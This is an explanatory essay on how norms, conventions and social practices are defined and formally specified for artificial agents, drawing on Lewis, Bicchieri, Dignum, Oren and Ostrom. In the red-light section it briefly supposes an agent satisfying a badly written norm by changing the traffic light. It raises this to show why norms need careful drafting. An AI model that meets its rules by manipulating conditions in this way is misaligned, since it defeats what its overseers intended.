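# Social norms and social practices for artificial agents: when a norm applies and how abstract norms become concrete rules

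## What are norms, conventions and social practices?

Norms, conventions and social practices are kinds of social rule. They are shared patterns of behaviour that let people predict what others will do and plan accordingly. A norm requires drivers to stop at a red light. Pedestrians on a crowded pavement keep to one side by convention, and a family's unwritten breakfast routine is a social practice. Since the early 1990s, computer scientists have tried to give artificial agents such rules so that programs and robots can work among people and one another without having every action scripted.

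*Incorporating social practices in BDI agent systems* (Cranefield and Dignum, 2019) starts with the example of a robot that looks after a disabled man who lives alone. Every morning the robot wakes him, makes sure he drinks some coffee and takes any pills he needs, and reads the newspaper with him. He looks at the pictures while the robot reads the articles aloud, because his hearing is better than his eyesight.

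A programmer could write this morning down as a fixed script, which would work until the man did something unforeseen, such as asking for the paper before the coffee. Then the interaction would break down, and after a few such mornings the man would stop trusting the robot. The robot could instead work out its best next move from scratch at every step, but that approach scales badly, since a home keeps changing and the robot would have to allow for every reaction the man might have. Cranefield and Dignum argue that both approaches have these problems, but they don't measure them. They look for a middle way in how people cope, which is to sort situations into familiar types and know roughly how each type goes.

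### Agents

In this literature, an agent is a program or robot that acts on its own. *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems* (Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen, 2006) cites the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who considers flexible autonomous action the core of agency. An autonomous agent operates without direct intervention by humans or others and has some control over its actions and internal state. A flexible agent reacts to its environment, takes the initiative, and interacts and cooperates with other agents. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in a common environment and affect one another.

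One widespread design is the BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true (there are coffee pods in the kitchen), its desires are its goals (the coffee is made), and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. The programmer writes the plans in advance and specifies which event triggers each one and under what conditions it can be used. A BDI agent therefore chooses among ready-made plans, whereas a planning system builds a new plan from a model of what each action would bring about.

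### Norms

Mellema, Jensen and Dignum (2020), in *Social rules for agent systems*, remark that many disciplines have long studied norms but there is still little consensus on what a norm is. In the 1960s, the sociologist Jack Gibbs found three elements in the definitions then in use: a group's judgement of how people ought to behave, its expectation of how they will behave, and its reactions to their behaviour, including sanctions. Boella and colleagues use a dictionary definition of a norm as a principle of right action that binds the members of a group and guides or regulates their conduct.

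A programmer needs to know the form of a norm, which joins a condition to a normative effect. When the condition holds, an agent, often only one in a certain role, must, must not or may do something. In the traffic example, the condition is a red light, the role is driver, and the effect is an obligation to stop. The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin described something similar in 1971. They wrote of pairs of sentences in which the first describes a case and the second gives its solution, and they called a system of sentences normative if at least one such pair follows from it. On their view, a legal code can contain many sentences that require nothing of anybody, so long as some requirement follows from the whole.

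Many of those other sentences are definitions. A regulative norm obliges, forbids or permits something, as the red-light norm does. A constitutive norm has the form "X counts as Y in context C" and gives a fact or an act its social meaning. Mellema and colleagues give the examples of an electric bike, which normally counts as a bicycle under Dutch traffic law, and a click on a web shop's "buy" button, which counts as accepting the terms of sale. The click is a brute fact, something that physically happens, while the acceptance is an institutional fact, which exists only because of the counts-as rule. Constitutive norms steer behaviour indirectly, because they determine which regulative norms apply. If lawmakers stopped treating electric bikes as ordinary bicycles, their riders might have to wear helmets, even if the rules for cyclists stayed the same.

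Norms also differ in where they get their force. An institution with recognised authority enforces legal norms, typically with fines. A social norm rests on the belief that other people follow the norm, and a community punishes violators mostly by thinking less of them. A moral norm, as Mellema and colleagues use the term, depends on a person's own values, so a person can hold one that nobody around them shares.

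### Why agents should be able to break norms

A designer can sometimes make a norm impossible to violate. For example, a school that forbids parents to park at its gate can put a barrier there. Researchers call this regimentation and distinguish it from enforcement, where violations remain possible but are detected and punished.

Regimentation was long the default in software. John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa complained in 1993 that specifications often excluded illegal behaviour, which left no way to specify what should happen when it occurred anyway. Researchers on normative multi-agent systems wanted norms that an agent could represent, reason about and even break. Part of their motive was autonomy. Boella and colleagues describe the general problem as making the whole system efficient while respecting its members' independence, which they think central control seriously threatens. Researchers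 also doubted that constraints could express everything a norm can. A prohibition translates easily into a constraint, but a permission, such as permission to use a resource under an access-control system, does not seem to. An agent that knows a norm can also take it into account when planning. Mellema and colleagues give the example of a cyclist who intends to obey the traffic rules and so leaves early for a meeting. If a device simply stopped the cyclist at each red light, the cyclist would have no such reason to leave early and would arrive late.

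Boella and colleagues include these ideas in their definition of a normative multi-agent system, in which the norms are explicit, the agents can decide whether to follow them, and the system specifies how, and how far, the agents may change them. This means somebody has to watch for violations and respond to them, which may not be enough in an open system. Boella and colleagues summarise a paper by Paul Davidsson and Stefan Johansson, which concludes that the more open an artificial society is, the more it has to rely on the owners and designers of the individual agents.

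Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen organised a symposium on the subject in April 2005, which drew sociologists and logicians as well as computer scientists. Seven years later, the field had no common theory. According to *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2012), a report on a seminar at the Dagstuhl computer-science centre in Germany, researchers had proposed norms for problems including coordination, security, electronic commerce and the organisation of agents, but many were inventing their own ad hoc concepts. At the same seminar, Natasha Alechina of the University of Nottingham pointed out that BDI programming languages typically gave agents no way to deliberate about obligations, prohibitions, sanctions and deadlines. She added that any remedy had to keep that deliberation computationally feasible, which in her view ruled out methods that search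 for the course of action with the fewest sanctions.

### Conventions

The philosopher David Lewis gave the most influential account of convention in his 1969 book *Convention*. He began with coordination problems, in which people have several ways to fit their actions together for mutual benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together at one of two restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same restaurant, whichever it is, and 0 otherwise. Meeting at either restaurant is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. For Lewis, a convention is an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem, and it sustains itself because nobody has a reason to stop following it while the others continue.

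His definition is stricter than this gloss. A regularity R in how the members of a group behave in a recurring situation is a convention exactly when five conditions hold every time the situation arises:

1. everyone follows R;
2. everyone expects all the others to follow R;
3. everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. everyone prefers universal conformity to R, provided that no more than one person would otherwise depart from it;
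5. some other regularity, which nobody could follow at the same time as R, would command the same preference if the group had settled on it.

The conditions must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, everyone knows that everyone knows this, and so on. The fifth condition captures the arbitrariness of conventions. Driving on the right is a convention because driving on the left would have worked as well. Eating and sleeping are just as regular, but they are not conventions because they have no such alternative. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

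Mellema and colleagues work with a shorter version, in which everyone conforms, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. It drops the alternative regularity and covers only what each person prefers to do, while Lewis's definition also covers what each prefers others to do. In a case from the economist Robert Sugden, people follow the rule that whoever already holds an item will fight to keep it and anyone else will give way. If fights are damaging enough, nobody gains by breaking this rule alone. The rule therefore meets the shorter definition, but not Lewis's, because each person would prefer the others always to give way.

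Either way, the preference has to be conditional, and programmers can easily get this wrong. A programmer who wants simulated pedestrians to keep right might give each of them a preference for the right-hand side. They will all keep right, but Mellema and colleagues point out that if every agent except one is switched to the left, the last one will still walk on the right, since its preference never depended on the others. They suggest giving the agents a preference for walking in straight lines without bumping into anyone, plus a slight bias to the right that breaks ties. Keeping to one side then follows from these preferences.

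Lewis's conditions contain no "ought", which the philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks is a mistake. She argues that a circle of friends may have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even when hardly anyone still sends them, because the convention concerns what people should do. Lewis had anticipated this objection. Someone who breaks a convention acts against other people's preferences as well as his own, so others will tend to reproach him, and conventions will tend to become norms. Gilbert replies that a tendency is not enough, since rational agents could keep up a convention without ever thinking that anyone ought to. Whether or not her objection defeats Lewis's analysis of human convention, it fits the simulated pedestrians, which coordinate without any notion of obligation unless a programmer adds one. Mellema and colleagues illustrate what this addition would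 change with the example of people who keep to the right of an empty street at night. A social norm gives them a reason to keep right even though the convention doesn't, since there is nobody to bump into.

### Social practices

The idea of a social practice comes from sociology, and Pierre Bourdieu and Anthony Giddens were early proponents of it. In *Toward a Theory of Social Practices* (2002), Andreas Reckwitz identified the main features of the approach from their work and that of others, and presented it as an alternative to theories that locate the social in minds, texts or exchanges between people. *Practice Theories* (2019), an entry in the Blackwell Encyclopedia of Sociology, describes practices as routinized behaviour that integrates bodily know-how, objects, technology, understandings and emotions.

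In *The Choreography of Everyday Life*, Pantzar and Shove reduce the ingredients of a practice to three, which they call stuff, image and skill. A practice begins when people link the three, lasts while they maintain the links, and disappears when the links break. One of their examples is Nordic walking, a kind of speed walking with two sticks. On their account, it became a practice only when people combined the sticks with a technique and some idea of what such walking was for. In *The Dynamics of Social Practice*, Shove, Pantzar and Watson (2012) use the names materials, meanings and competences for these ingredients.

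Researchers on artificial agents have adapted the trio. Mellema and colleagues, who credit Reckwitz and Shove, divide a practice as follows:

- **Resources** are the time, the place, the objects and the types of actor involved. On the robot's mornings they include the cups, the coffee, the newspaper, the robot and the man.
- **Activities** are the types of action that participants can expect, possibly with an order: waking, serving coffee, reading.
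- **Meaning** is the social interpretation of those actions, and the social purpose they serve. The man might take cold or weak coffee as a sign that the robot does not care how he is.

The second item is types of action, whereas the sociologists wrote of skill, which a person carries from one occasion to the next. Cranefield and Dignum keep the word "competence" but extend it to cover what each party can do and what the others expect it to do. This change makes sense for programmers, because a list of expected actions is easier to encode than know-how. Mellema and colleagues also narrow the concept of a social practice by requiring direct interaction between people. This excludes doing the laundry alone, which some sociologists include.

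A familiar practice saves an agent some reasoning. Once the agent recognises the practice's resources, it can expect certain activities and assume that the others are competent to carry them out. Afterwards, it can assume both physical and social effects, for example that the man has had his coffee and feels looked after. These are expectations, meaning assumptions about what others will do, and they can fail without anyone breaking a rule. Friends who go shopping together may look in windows, stop at a café or buy something, in any order, and may skip some of these. If the man with the care robot would rather watch television one morning than hear the newspaper, he has not violated anything, and the robot has to find another way to keep him company.

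## How does a norm differ from a social practice?

Cranefield and Dignum argue that a norm usually requires a very specific behaviour under precisely defined conditions, while a social practice covers a general kind of situation. A practice gives its participants a set of loosely coupled expectations, some of which can fail while the rest still hold. This is why a driver who runs a red light has broken a rule, but the man who watches television instead of hearing the newspaper read aloud has only done something unexpected. Norms and practices also have a good deal in common, since both apply in certain situations and to people in certain roles. Both create expectations too, because people generally expect others to follow a norm.

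Going to work is one example of a social practice. Someone who normally drives there knows the usual means of transport, how long each takes and what the traffic is like. If the weather is exceptionally bad, the practice does not oblige them to take the car. They can use this knowledge to make a new plan, such as taking a train or staying at home.

### Abstract norms and unregulated matters

Some norms are much less definite than the red-light rule. "Drive carefully" doesn't specify an action, and Cranefield and Dignum say that somebody has to translate it into concrete norms for specific situations. They distinguish this need for translation from the looseness of a practice, which governs only some parts of a situation and leaves the others free.

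A gap in an abstract norm is an unanswered question about what the norm requires, while a gap in a practice is a matter on which the practice requires nothing. A family's drive to school, the main case in the formal model of practices in *Social Practices* (Dignum, 2022), can illustrate both. "Drive carefully" applies throughout the journey. If it begins to snow and the parent driving has no idea what careful driving in snow involves, the norm still requires something, and the parent can get it wrong. The practice, however, lets the route vary with the traffic and leaves the conversation in the car entirely up to the family, so nobody can get the conversation wrong in this way.

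### How people treat norms and practices

Mellema and colleagues, who include Dignum, compare practices with social norms and conventions in more detail, starting with social meaning. Suppose some people, out of concern for the environment, start driving at 100 km/h on a road where others drive at 120. In time, driving at 100 may come to mean that the driver cares about the environment. Onlookers can only infer this from the behaviour, so they will think the same of a driver who is slow because of distraction. According to Mellema and colleagues, a convention has no such meaning, and a social norm means only that whoever follows it conforms to society.

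Practices are also more closely tied to particular situations than social norms are. A practice includes its own time, place and objects, and two people can have one to themselves, like a couple who always walk hand in hand. A social norm typically regulates what anyone in a certain role does, in many different settings, and it needs a wide following. Legal norms differ even more from practices, because a law remains a law when people ignore it, while a practice disappears once nobody takes part.

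Conventions, social norms and practices also differ in how much credit people get for following them. People get no credit for following a convention, because doing so is in their own interest, and a little for following social norms, as good members of society. According to Mellema and colleagues, taking part in a practice earns more credit because nobody has to do it. They give the example of vegetarians, who may gain a reputation for promoting the environment and healthy living. This is the least convincing part of the comparison, because few people gain status by having breakfast with their family, which is just as much a practice. Vegetarians may stand out because most people around them eat meat.

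Norms and practices differ more clearly in how people respond to deviation. Breaking a convention inconveniences the person who breaks it. For example, someone who walks on the left while everyone else keeps right will bump into people. A man who stops in the middle of the street to greet a friend may suffer no inconvenience, but passers-by may tell him to move aside because he has violated a social norm. When someone departs from a practice, the others can adapt, switch to a different practice or carry on without one. Footballers who have only one goal, for instance, can agree to play with one. Mellema and colleagues conclude that there is "no special onus on the violator" of a practice.

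All of this is conceptual analysis with invented examples. Mellema and colleagues report no observations of how people reward or punish one another.

### How one kind of rule grows into another

Keeping right on a pavement can fall under several kinds of rule in turn. Mellema and colleagues suggest that in countries where people drive on the right, pedestrians begin to keep right simply because they are used to it, which they call a practice. Once almost everyone does it, keeping right is also the easiest way to get down the street, and it becomes a convention. If it lasts, people may come to think that keeping right is better than keeping left or swerving around. It is then a social norm, and some people will keep right even on an empty street at night. It would become a moral norm if people thought keeping right was good in itself, regardless of what others did. Lawmakers could turn it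 into a legal norm by specifying when and to whom it applies and what happens to violators.

Mellema and colleagues take the idea that expectations can grow into norms through conventions from *The Prescriptive Destiny of Predictive Attitudes* by Castelfranchi, Giardini and colleagues (2003). Their own account starts with behavioural patterns, meaning any repeated behaviour, even when people treat others as mere obstacles, as in pushing through a crowd. Practices can develop from these patterns, and conventions can develop from either. Social norms often grow out of conventions, but don't have to. A social norm becomes a moral one when it has been stable for a long time, no longer depends on its original context and has become linked to a value. For example, Dutch women used to stay at home with the children because that was what people normally did, and later people came to see it as morally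 better.

A rule can stop at any point on the map, and some rules move in the other direction. When the Netherlands raised the speed limit on some motorways from 120 to 130 km/h, many drivers kept to the old limit, even though it no longer had legal force. Mellema and colleagues offer the map as a tool for thinking, not as a strict classification.

Walking on the right of the pavement is an awkward example of a practice, however, because Mellema and colleagues say that practices carry social meaning but that walking on the right has no particular meaning. In their conclusion, they describe keeping right in traffic as starting from a mere behavioural pattern, which fits their definitions better. Keeping right on an empty street also doesn't prove that a norm exists. The person may be acting out of habit, which Mellema and colleagues describe as automatic behaviour that no longer depends on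 the person's current beliefs.

### Problems with the contrast

Mellema and colleagues say all norms are abstract to some degree, because they specify kinds of behaviour or desirable situations. They add that norms usually get more abstract when they become laws, since a rule about a desired result covers more cases than one about an action. This weakens Cranefield and Dignum's claim that norms usually dictate very specific behaviour. The claim fits the red light example, but legal systems also contain many norms like "drive carefully".

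Their other claim, that a norm specifies exactly when it applies, has the opposite weakness, because it suits laws better than social norms. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) points out that a legal norm explicitly specifies its conditions, the people it binds and the penalties for breaking it, whereas a social norm is much less specific. Setman and Kelly (2020) mention the rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation, which influence people without anyone having to write them down. Few people could say exactly when such a rule begins to apply. A social norm can therefore be vague about both when it applies and what it requires, while a law can be vague about only the second. Cranefield and Dignum's account is closest to a norm that somebody has already written out for a program.

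Practices can also contain norms, so comparing the two is partly a comparison of a whole with one of its parts. Dignum lists norms among the expectations that make up a practice, alongside the usual patterns of action, the landmarks that participants expect to reach, and the conditions under which the practice starts and ends. On the drive to school, for example, everyone has to wear a seatbelt and the parent has to obey the traffic rules. Cranefield and Dignum also include a norm in the robot's morning routine, which is that the robot should ask the man whether he wants coffee before it starts making any.

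This makes it harder to accept that nobody is to blame when a practice breaks down. Dignum himself distinguishes participants who try to do their part and fail from those who don't do what the others expected. His logic has one operator for attempting a result, which holds when an agent performs an action that can bring the result about, and another for seeing to it that the result occurs, which requires an action that is certain to succeed. A parent whose car breaks down on the way to school has attempted to get the children there, while one who stays in bed has not. Dignum notes that this difference can have different consequences, but he doesn't say what they are.

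Mellema and colleagues also say that a person who fails to return a greeting may seem rude and lose status. They treat the greeting as a ritual, a fixed sequence of actions done mainly for its social meaning, and they say rituals carry social penalties that practices don't. But elsewhere in the paper they call the handshake a practice, and refusing one can seem just as rude.

One explanation for such blame is that people who go along with a pattern for long enough have in effect agreed to it. In *A convention or (tacit) agreement betwixt us*, Andrighetto, Tummolini and colleagues argue that conventions can create tacit agreements without any communication, partly because in some contexts people naturally take everyone's silence to confirm the others' expectations. Their argument is about conventions, but it seems to apply equally to a family that has had breakfast together for years. Someone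 who stops coming without telling the others has let them go on relying on that person to be there.

### Bicchieri's two kinds of expectation

Bicchieri distinguishes social rules by what people believe about one another, so it makes no difference how precisely anyone has stated the rule. She uses three ingredients:

- **Empirical expectations**: a person believes that a sufficiently large part of the relevant group follows the rule.
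- **Normative expectations**: the person believes that a sufficiently large part of the group thinks people ought to follow it, and may punish those who don't.
- **A conditional preference**: the person prefers to follow the rule if they hold the relevant expectations, and would otherwise disregard it.

A convention needs only empirical expectations and a preference that depends on them. A social norm also needs normative expectations. People follow moral norms unconditionally, or at least regard them as binding whatever others do. Bicchieri uses excuses to illustrate the difference between social and moral norms. "I did not pay my dues because I know nobody pays" is a reasonable defence for breaking a social norm, but a soldier cannot excuse murdering prisoners by saying that his comrades did it too.

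Normative expectations are beliefs about other people's beliefs, and they can differ from what a person privately thinks is right. Bicchieri predicts that when the two conflict, people will usually act on what they think the group believes. A norm that most people dislike can therefore survive as long as each of them thinks the others support it and nobody dares to speak up. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Someone who only watched such a group might conclude that its members approved of the norm.

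She introduces these distinctions because game theory alone cannot separate norms from conventions. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each is better off defecting whatever the other does. They therefore both defect, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. A norm of cooperation, backed by sanctions, changes what each outcome is worth to a player:

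| Own choice | Other player's choice | Value without the norm | Value with the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | Second best | Best |
| Cooperate | Defect | Worst | Worst |
| Defect | Cooperate | Best | Third best |
| Defect | Defect | Third best | Second best |

With the norm in place, the best response to cooperation is to cooperate, and the best response to defection is still to defect. There are now two equilibria, one in which both players follow the norm and one in which neither does. This makes it a coordination game, like those people solve with conventions, and we can't tell from the payoffs whether people cooperate because they want to coordinate or because they fear punishment.

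Bicchieri considers a case that looks like both a convention and a norm. Two people need a common signalling code, either Red or Blue. Each prefers a different one, but both would rather share a code than use their favourite alone. They settle on Red and later agree on a fine for anyone who uses Blue, so the rule now has a sanction, like a norm. She thinks whether it is a norm or a convention depends on why they stick to Red. If they do so because they want to communicate, it remains a convention despite the fine.

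Bicchieri holds that conventions arise where people's interests coincide and social norms arise where an individual's interests can conflict with the group's. This is a problem for Mellema and colleagues' account of the pavement. Pedestrians already want to avoid bumping into one another, so keeping right is unlikely to become a social norm, however long the convention lasts. The man chatting in the middle of the street is a better example of where a social norm could arise, because he loses nothing by standing there but everyone else has to walk around him. Mellema and colleagues use the same case to show that a social norm can develop without first being a convention, so the two accounts agree on it.

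Bicchieri suggests how a routine might become something people think they ought to follow. People have an ingrained tendency to conclude that whatever is usually done must be right. After a while they feel entitled to expect it of others, even though this supposed entitlement rests only on their habit of doing it and seeing it done. A practice could become partly normative in this way without anyone deciding that it should.

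Her chapter doesn't treat practices as a separate kind of rule, but one can apply her distinction to each expectation within a practice. On the drive to school, the children may expect to sing in the car without anyone thinking they ought to. They also expect one another to wear seatbelts, and they know their parents will object if they don't. Classifying each expectation is more useful than asking whether the whole drive is a norm or a practice. To do so, researchers could ask people what they think others do and what they think others approve of, and then see whether their behaviour changes when those beliefs do.

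### Do shared practices exist?

The comparison so far has assumed that a group can share a practice. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), Stephen Turner doubts that this idea explains anything. He criticises theories that treat a practice as a tacit understanding shared by a group's members, and argues that there is no plausible mechanism for passing such an understanding from one person to another. The philosopher Joseph Rouse, who has used the concept of practices himself, summarises the further objections that similar behaviour does not justify inferring a shared source and that it is mysterious how a practice could cause anything.

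According to *The Habitual Conception of Action and Social Theory*, Turner thinks that people who behave alike produce and reproduce habits rather than practices. If everyone in a family comes down to breakfast at eight, each of them may have a separate habit, acquired in a different way, and they may share nothing beyond the behavior itself.

*Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice* (1998) rejects this alternative as "needlessly atomistic" because it relies on individual habits for the whole explanation. Mellema and colleagues don't discuss Turner, but they consider a similar idea. They accept that, from the outside, a practice may look like several people performing their habits at the same time. In their view, a practice differs because the participants know they are taking part in it and check whether the others are doing what they expect. This account bases practices on what individuals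 know and watch for, without assuming a hidden object that they all possess. It doesn't explain how their expectations came to match, which is the problem Turner raised.

Much of the computer science can avoid this problem because it uses practices for a different purpose. In *Explaining Practices*, Ylikoski (2003) concludes that Turner's arguments work against common attempts to explain behaviour by practices, but not against the concept of practices in general, which has many legitimate uses besides explanation. Dignum takes practices as given and fixed, and doesn't try to explain where they come from. He adds an axiom to his logic which states that whenever a practice is active, its participants have a common belief that it is. This common belief is the counterpart of Lewis's common knowledge.

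The axiom assumes that the participants agree on what they are doing. A programmer can ensure this for two programs by giving them the same description of the practice. It is harder with the care robot, because the man has never seen the robot's description of his morning and may understand the routine differently, so somebody would have to check that he and the robot agree.

Turner's criticism can also apply to norms. Ylikoski traces Turner's main arguments to two principles that should constrain every social theory. Bicchieri's account of norms seems able to satisfy both, because it bases norms on individuals' beliefs about one another, which can vary and be wrong.

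### A difference of kind or degree?

Norms and social practices differ only in degree in how specific they are. Norms range from specific ones, such as stopping at a red light, to abstract ones, such as "drive carefully", and practices also vary in detail. Mellema and colleagues also expect one kind of rule to change gradually into another, and they allow several kinds to govern the same behaviour at once.

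A mistaken prediction differs in kind from a violation, but this distinction applies to single expectations, and the same practice can contain both sorts. A programmer has to decide which sort each expectation is. Dignum's logic marks the violation of a norm with special symbols, each of which is either true or false in any given state. Human groups are less clear-cut. Bicchieri requires only that a "sufficiently large" part of a group thinks people ought to follow a rule, and she accepts that individuals set this threshold differently. In a family where only the grandmother minds if someone misses breakfast, one child may feel obliged to come down while another sees nothing wrong with staying in bed.

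## How is it written down when a norm applies?

A family can get through breakfast without settling who has to be there. A program that must obey a norm, or catch others breaking it, needs a definite answer at every moment. Whoever writes the norm therefore has to specify whom it binds, when it starts to bind them and when it stops. A full specification has six parts:

- the role (x), meaning the agents that the norm binds;
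- the activation condition (a), which brings the norm into force;
- the maintenance condition (b), which must stay true while the norm is in force;
- the expiration condition (c), which ends it;
- the target (t), meaning the state or action that the norm requires or forbids;
- a sanction, which penalises a violation, or a repair, which puts it right.

The first five can be written as the formula $O_{a,b,c,x}(t)$, where $O$ stands for obligation. It means that once $a$ holds, anyone in role $x$ ought to bring about $t$, and must keep $b$ true in the meantime, until $c$ holds. A sanction usually needs its own norm, which comes into force when someone violates the original one.

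*Towards a Formalisation of Electronic Contracting Environments* (Oren, Panagiotidi and colleagues, 2008) uses nearly the same parts to write contract clauses that software can monitor. Each norm has one condition that must hold while the norm is in force, instead of separate target and maintenance conditions. The paper uses "target" to mean the agents that a norm binds. Its norms also have no slot for sanctions. Instead, further norms permit or oblige some agent to impose penalties.

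### The life cycle of a norm

Oren and colleagues treat a written norm as a template, which they call an abstract norm even if its wording is perfectly concrete. It has no force until its activation condition comes true for particular people and things, which creates an instance of it. If a contract requires a garage to repair any car that arrives at its workshop, two arrivals create two instances, and the garage can honour one and break the other. The life of an obligation then has these stages:

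1. Inactive: the activation condition has not yet held, so there is no instance.
2. Active: the instance stays in force until its expiration condition holds, even if the activation condition stops holding before then.
3. Violated: the instance is in force but its condition is false.
4. Expired: the expiration condition holds. The instance counts as fulfilled if it is not in violation at that moment, and as unfulfilled if it is.

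An instance can skip the third stage, or enter it and then leave. In most formal theories of norms, a violation is final, but here an agent can undo it.

Oren and colleagues illustrate this with a garage, Bob Repairs, that signs a contract with an insurance broker. One clause requires the garage to repair a car within seven days of the start of the contract, provided the car is at the workshop. Its condition is that the seven days have not passed or the garage has repaired the car. Another clause requires the garage to pay a fine if it violates the repair clause. When the car arrives, the repair clause becomes active. Seven days pass without a repair, so the garage violates the repair clause, which activates the fine clause. The garage pays, which fulfils the fine clause. When it finally repairs the car, the repair clause is no longer violated and expires as fulfilled.

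A late repair therefore ends with the same status as a punctual one, except for the fine. This suits contracts, because a customer usually still wants the car after the deadline, and penalties can keep growing while the violation lasts. If the customer would rather take the car elsewhere, the clause can expire after seven days whether or not the garage has done the work. A garage that hasn't done it would then owe the fine but no repair.

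The fine clause works less well. Its condition is that the garage has paid, which is false when the clause comes into force. By Oren and colleagues' definition, the garage therefore violates the clause immediately, before it has had any chance to pay. The repair clause avoids this problem because its condition allows for the seven days. In this format, the condition for any task that takes time has to include the time allowed.

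### The red-light norm in full

With these parts, "stop at a red light" becomes something a program can check:

- Role: the driver of a car.
- Activation condition: the light is red and the car has not yet reached the stop line.
- Maintenance condition: the car stays behind the stop line.
- Expiration condition: the light is green.
- Target: the car stops.
- Sanction: a further norm requires a driver who violates this one to pay a fine, and expires when the driver has paid.

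The activation condition mentions the stop line because a driver may already be in the junction when the light changes. Without that clause, that driver would immediately violate the norm.

For detecting violations, the maintenance condition matters more than the target. A driver who slows down early and reaches the line just as the light turns green has never stopped, but hasn't jumped the light either. A monitor should therefore check whether the car crosses the line. With that as the condition, here is what happens when two cars approach the same light side by side:

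| Time | Light | Car that stops | Status of its norm | Car that crosses | Status of its norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Green | 60 m before the line | Inactive | 60 m before the line | Inactive |
| 2 seconds | Red | 40 m before the line | Active | 40 m before the line | Active |
| 6 seconds | Red | Standing at the line | Active | Just past the line | Violated; fine norm active |
| 30 seconds | Green | Standing at the line | Expired, fulfilled | Several streets away | Expired, unfulfilled; fine norm active |
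| 10 days | – | – | – | Driver pays the fine | Fine norm expired, fulfilled |

Suppose another driver rolls a metre over the line and reverses while the light is still red. Violations are not final in Oren and colleagues' scheme, so this driver's norm would expire as fulfilled, although the fine would still be due. To prevent the norm from expiring as fulfilled, the condition could be that the car has not crossed the line since the light turned red. Once the car crosses, that condition stays false until the light changes.

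Whether "the light is red" appears in the activation condition or in the target changes what the norm requires. Suppose a programmer leaves the activation condition empty, so that the norm always applies, and writes the target as "the light is red and the car is standing still". A driver passing a green light would then violate the norm, and an agent trying to comply would have a reason to turn the light red.

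A more careful programmer could write the target as "the car does not cross the line while the light is red". This version forbids the same crossings as the original, but it binds every driver all the time, even on a motorway with no lights. A program could no longer identify the duties that currently matter by listing its active norms. The norm would also never expire, so drivers could never fulfil it, only avoid violating it. An agent that can control traffic signals could also satisfy the norm by switching the light to green. The original leaves this loophole open, since a green light ends the obligation, but it doesn't make the colour of the light part of what the driver is supposed to bring about.

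### Deadlines and states to maintain

Paying a fine is something to get done once, and doing nothing is no violation until the deadline passes. Staying behind a stop line is something to keep up, and one lapse is enough to violate the norm. A format that Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018) describe in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, their survey of the field, handles both cases. A norm in this format consists of a condition, an obligation or prohibition concerning some state, a deadline and a sanction. Once the condition has held, the norm remains in force until someone obeys or violates it, which depends on whether the state or the deadline comes first:

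| | The state comes first | The deadline comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Obeyed | Violated |
| Prohibition | Violated | Obeyed |

A duty to maintain a state is thus a prohibition on leaving it. In this format, the red-light norm prohibits being past the line, the "deadline" is when the light turns green, and the sanction is a fine. The duty to pay the fine is an obligation with an ordinary deadline, say 30 days, and the driver is not in violation during those 30 days.

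The norm ends when it is violated, so reversing back over the line would change nothing. Likewise, a garage that missed its deadline would owe no repair unless another norm required one. Drafters can write such follow-up duties as a chain. In one of Alechina and colleagues' examples, a customer must pay an invoice within 7 days, failing that pay it with 5 per cent interest within 15 days, or failing that with 10 per cent within a month. They also describe a format by Knobbout, Dastani and Meyer that lists repair actions in the norm itself. A traveller in a railway station, for instance, is in violation until he buys a subscription.

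A snapshot is enough to check some norms, such as a limit of eight people in a lift. It is not enough for a conditional norm with a deadline, because whether someone has violated it depends on how the situation arose. A car standing past the line under a red light may have crossed on red, or it may have crossed on green and got stuck in traffic. Alechina and colleagues therefore define violation over the history so far. An agent violates an obligation at the moment when three things are true:

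1. the deadline has arrived;
2. the required state does not hold;
3. the norm's condition holds now, or held at some earlier moment since which neither the required state nor the deadline has occurred.

If the condition and the deadline arrive together, the agent has no time to comply and is in violation immediately.

### The grammar of institutions

Political scientists arrived at a similar anatomy while studying how people manage shared resources such as irrigation systems. Crawford and Ostrom (1995), in *A Grammar of Institutions*, divide the statements that guide people's conduct into five components: attributes (who), deontic (may, must or must not), aim (what), conditions (when and where) and "or else" (the sanction). They sort statements into types by which components are present. Watkins and Westphal (2015), in *People Don’t Talk in Institutional Statements*, parse these examples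 of Ostrom's:

- A rule has all five components: villagers must not let their animals trample the irrigation channels, or else the owner has to pay a fine.
- A norm has no "or else": anyone who uses the microwave must clean up their own mess.
- A strategy has no deontic either: when a phone call gets disconnected, the person who placed it calls back.

In this terminology, "stop at a red light" is a rule if there is a fine for crossing and a norm if there isn't. A strategy resembles one of Lewis's conventions, since it solves a coordination problem without any "ought". For Ostrom, an "or else" has to be a sanction that would not happen unless people had made the rule and enforced it, so a crash caused by driving on the wrong side of the road does not count.

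The conditions component covers two different things. Using the microwave triggers the duty to clean it. Watkins and Westphal also label the irrigation channels a condition, but these limit what the rule forbids, since the animals may trample other places. In *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook*, Frantz and Siddiki (2020) split the component into activation conditions, which specify the setting in which a statement applies, and execution constraints, which qualify the action. If a text contains neither, they assume that the statement applies under all conditions and without constraints. In one of their examples, organic farmers may sell their produce under the organic label if they apply for certification. Applying is the activation condition, and "under the organic label" is the execution constraint, so the statement doesn't cover unlabelled sales.

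In the red light example, the colour is an activation condition and "behind the line" is an execution constraint on stopping. *IG Parser* (2025), a software package for encoding statements in the revised grammar, has a separate symbol for each, so a coder has to decide whether a phrase expresses a condition or a constraint.

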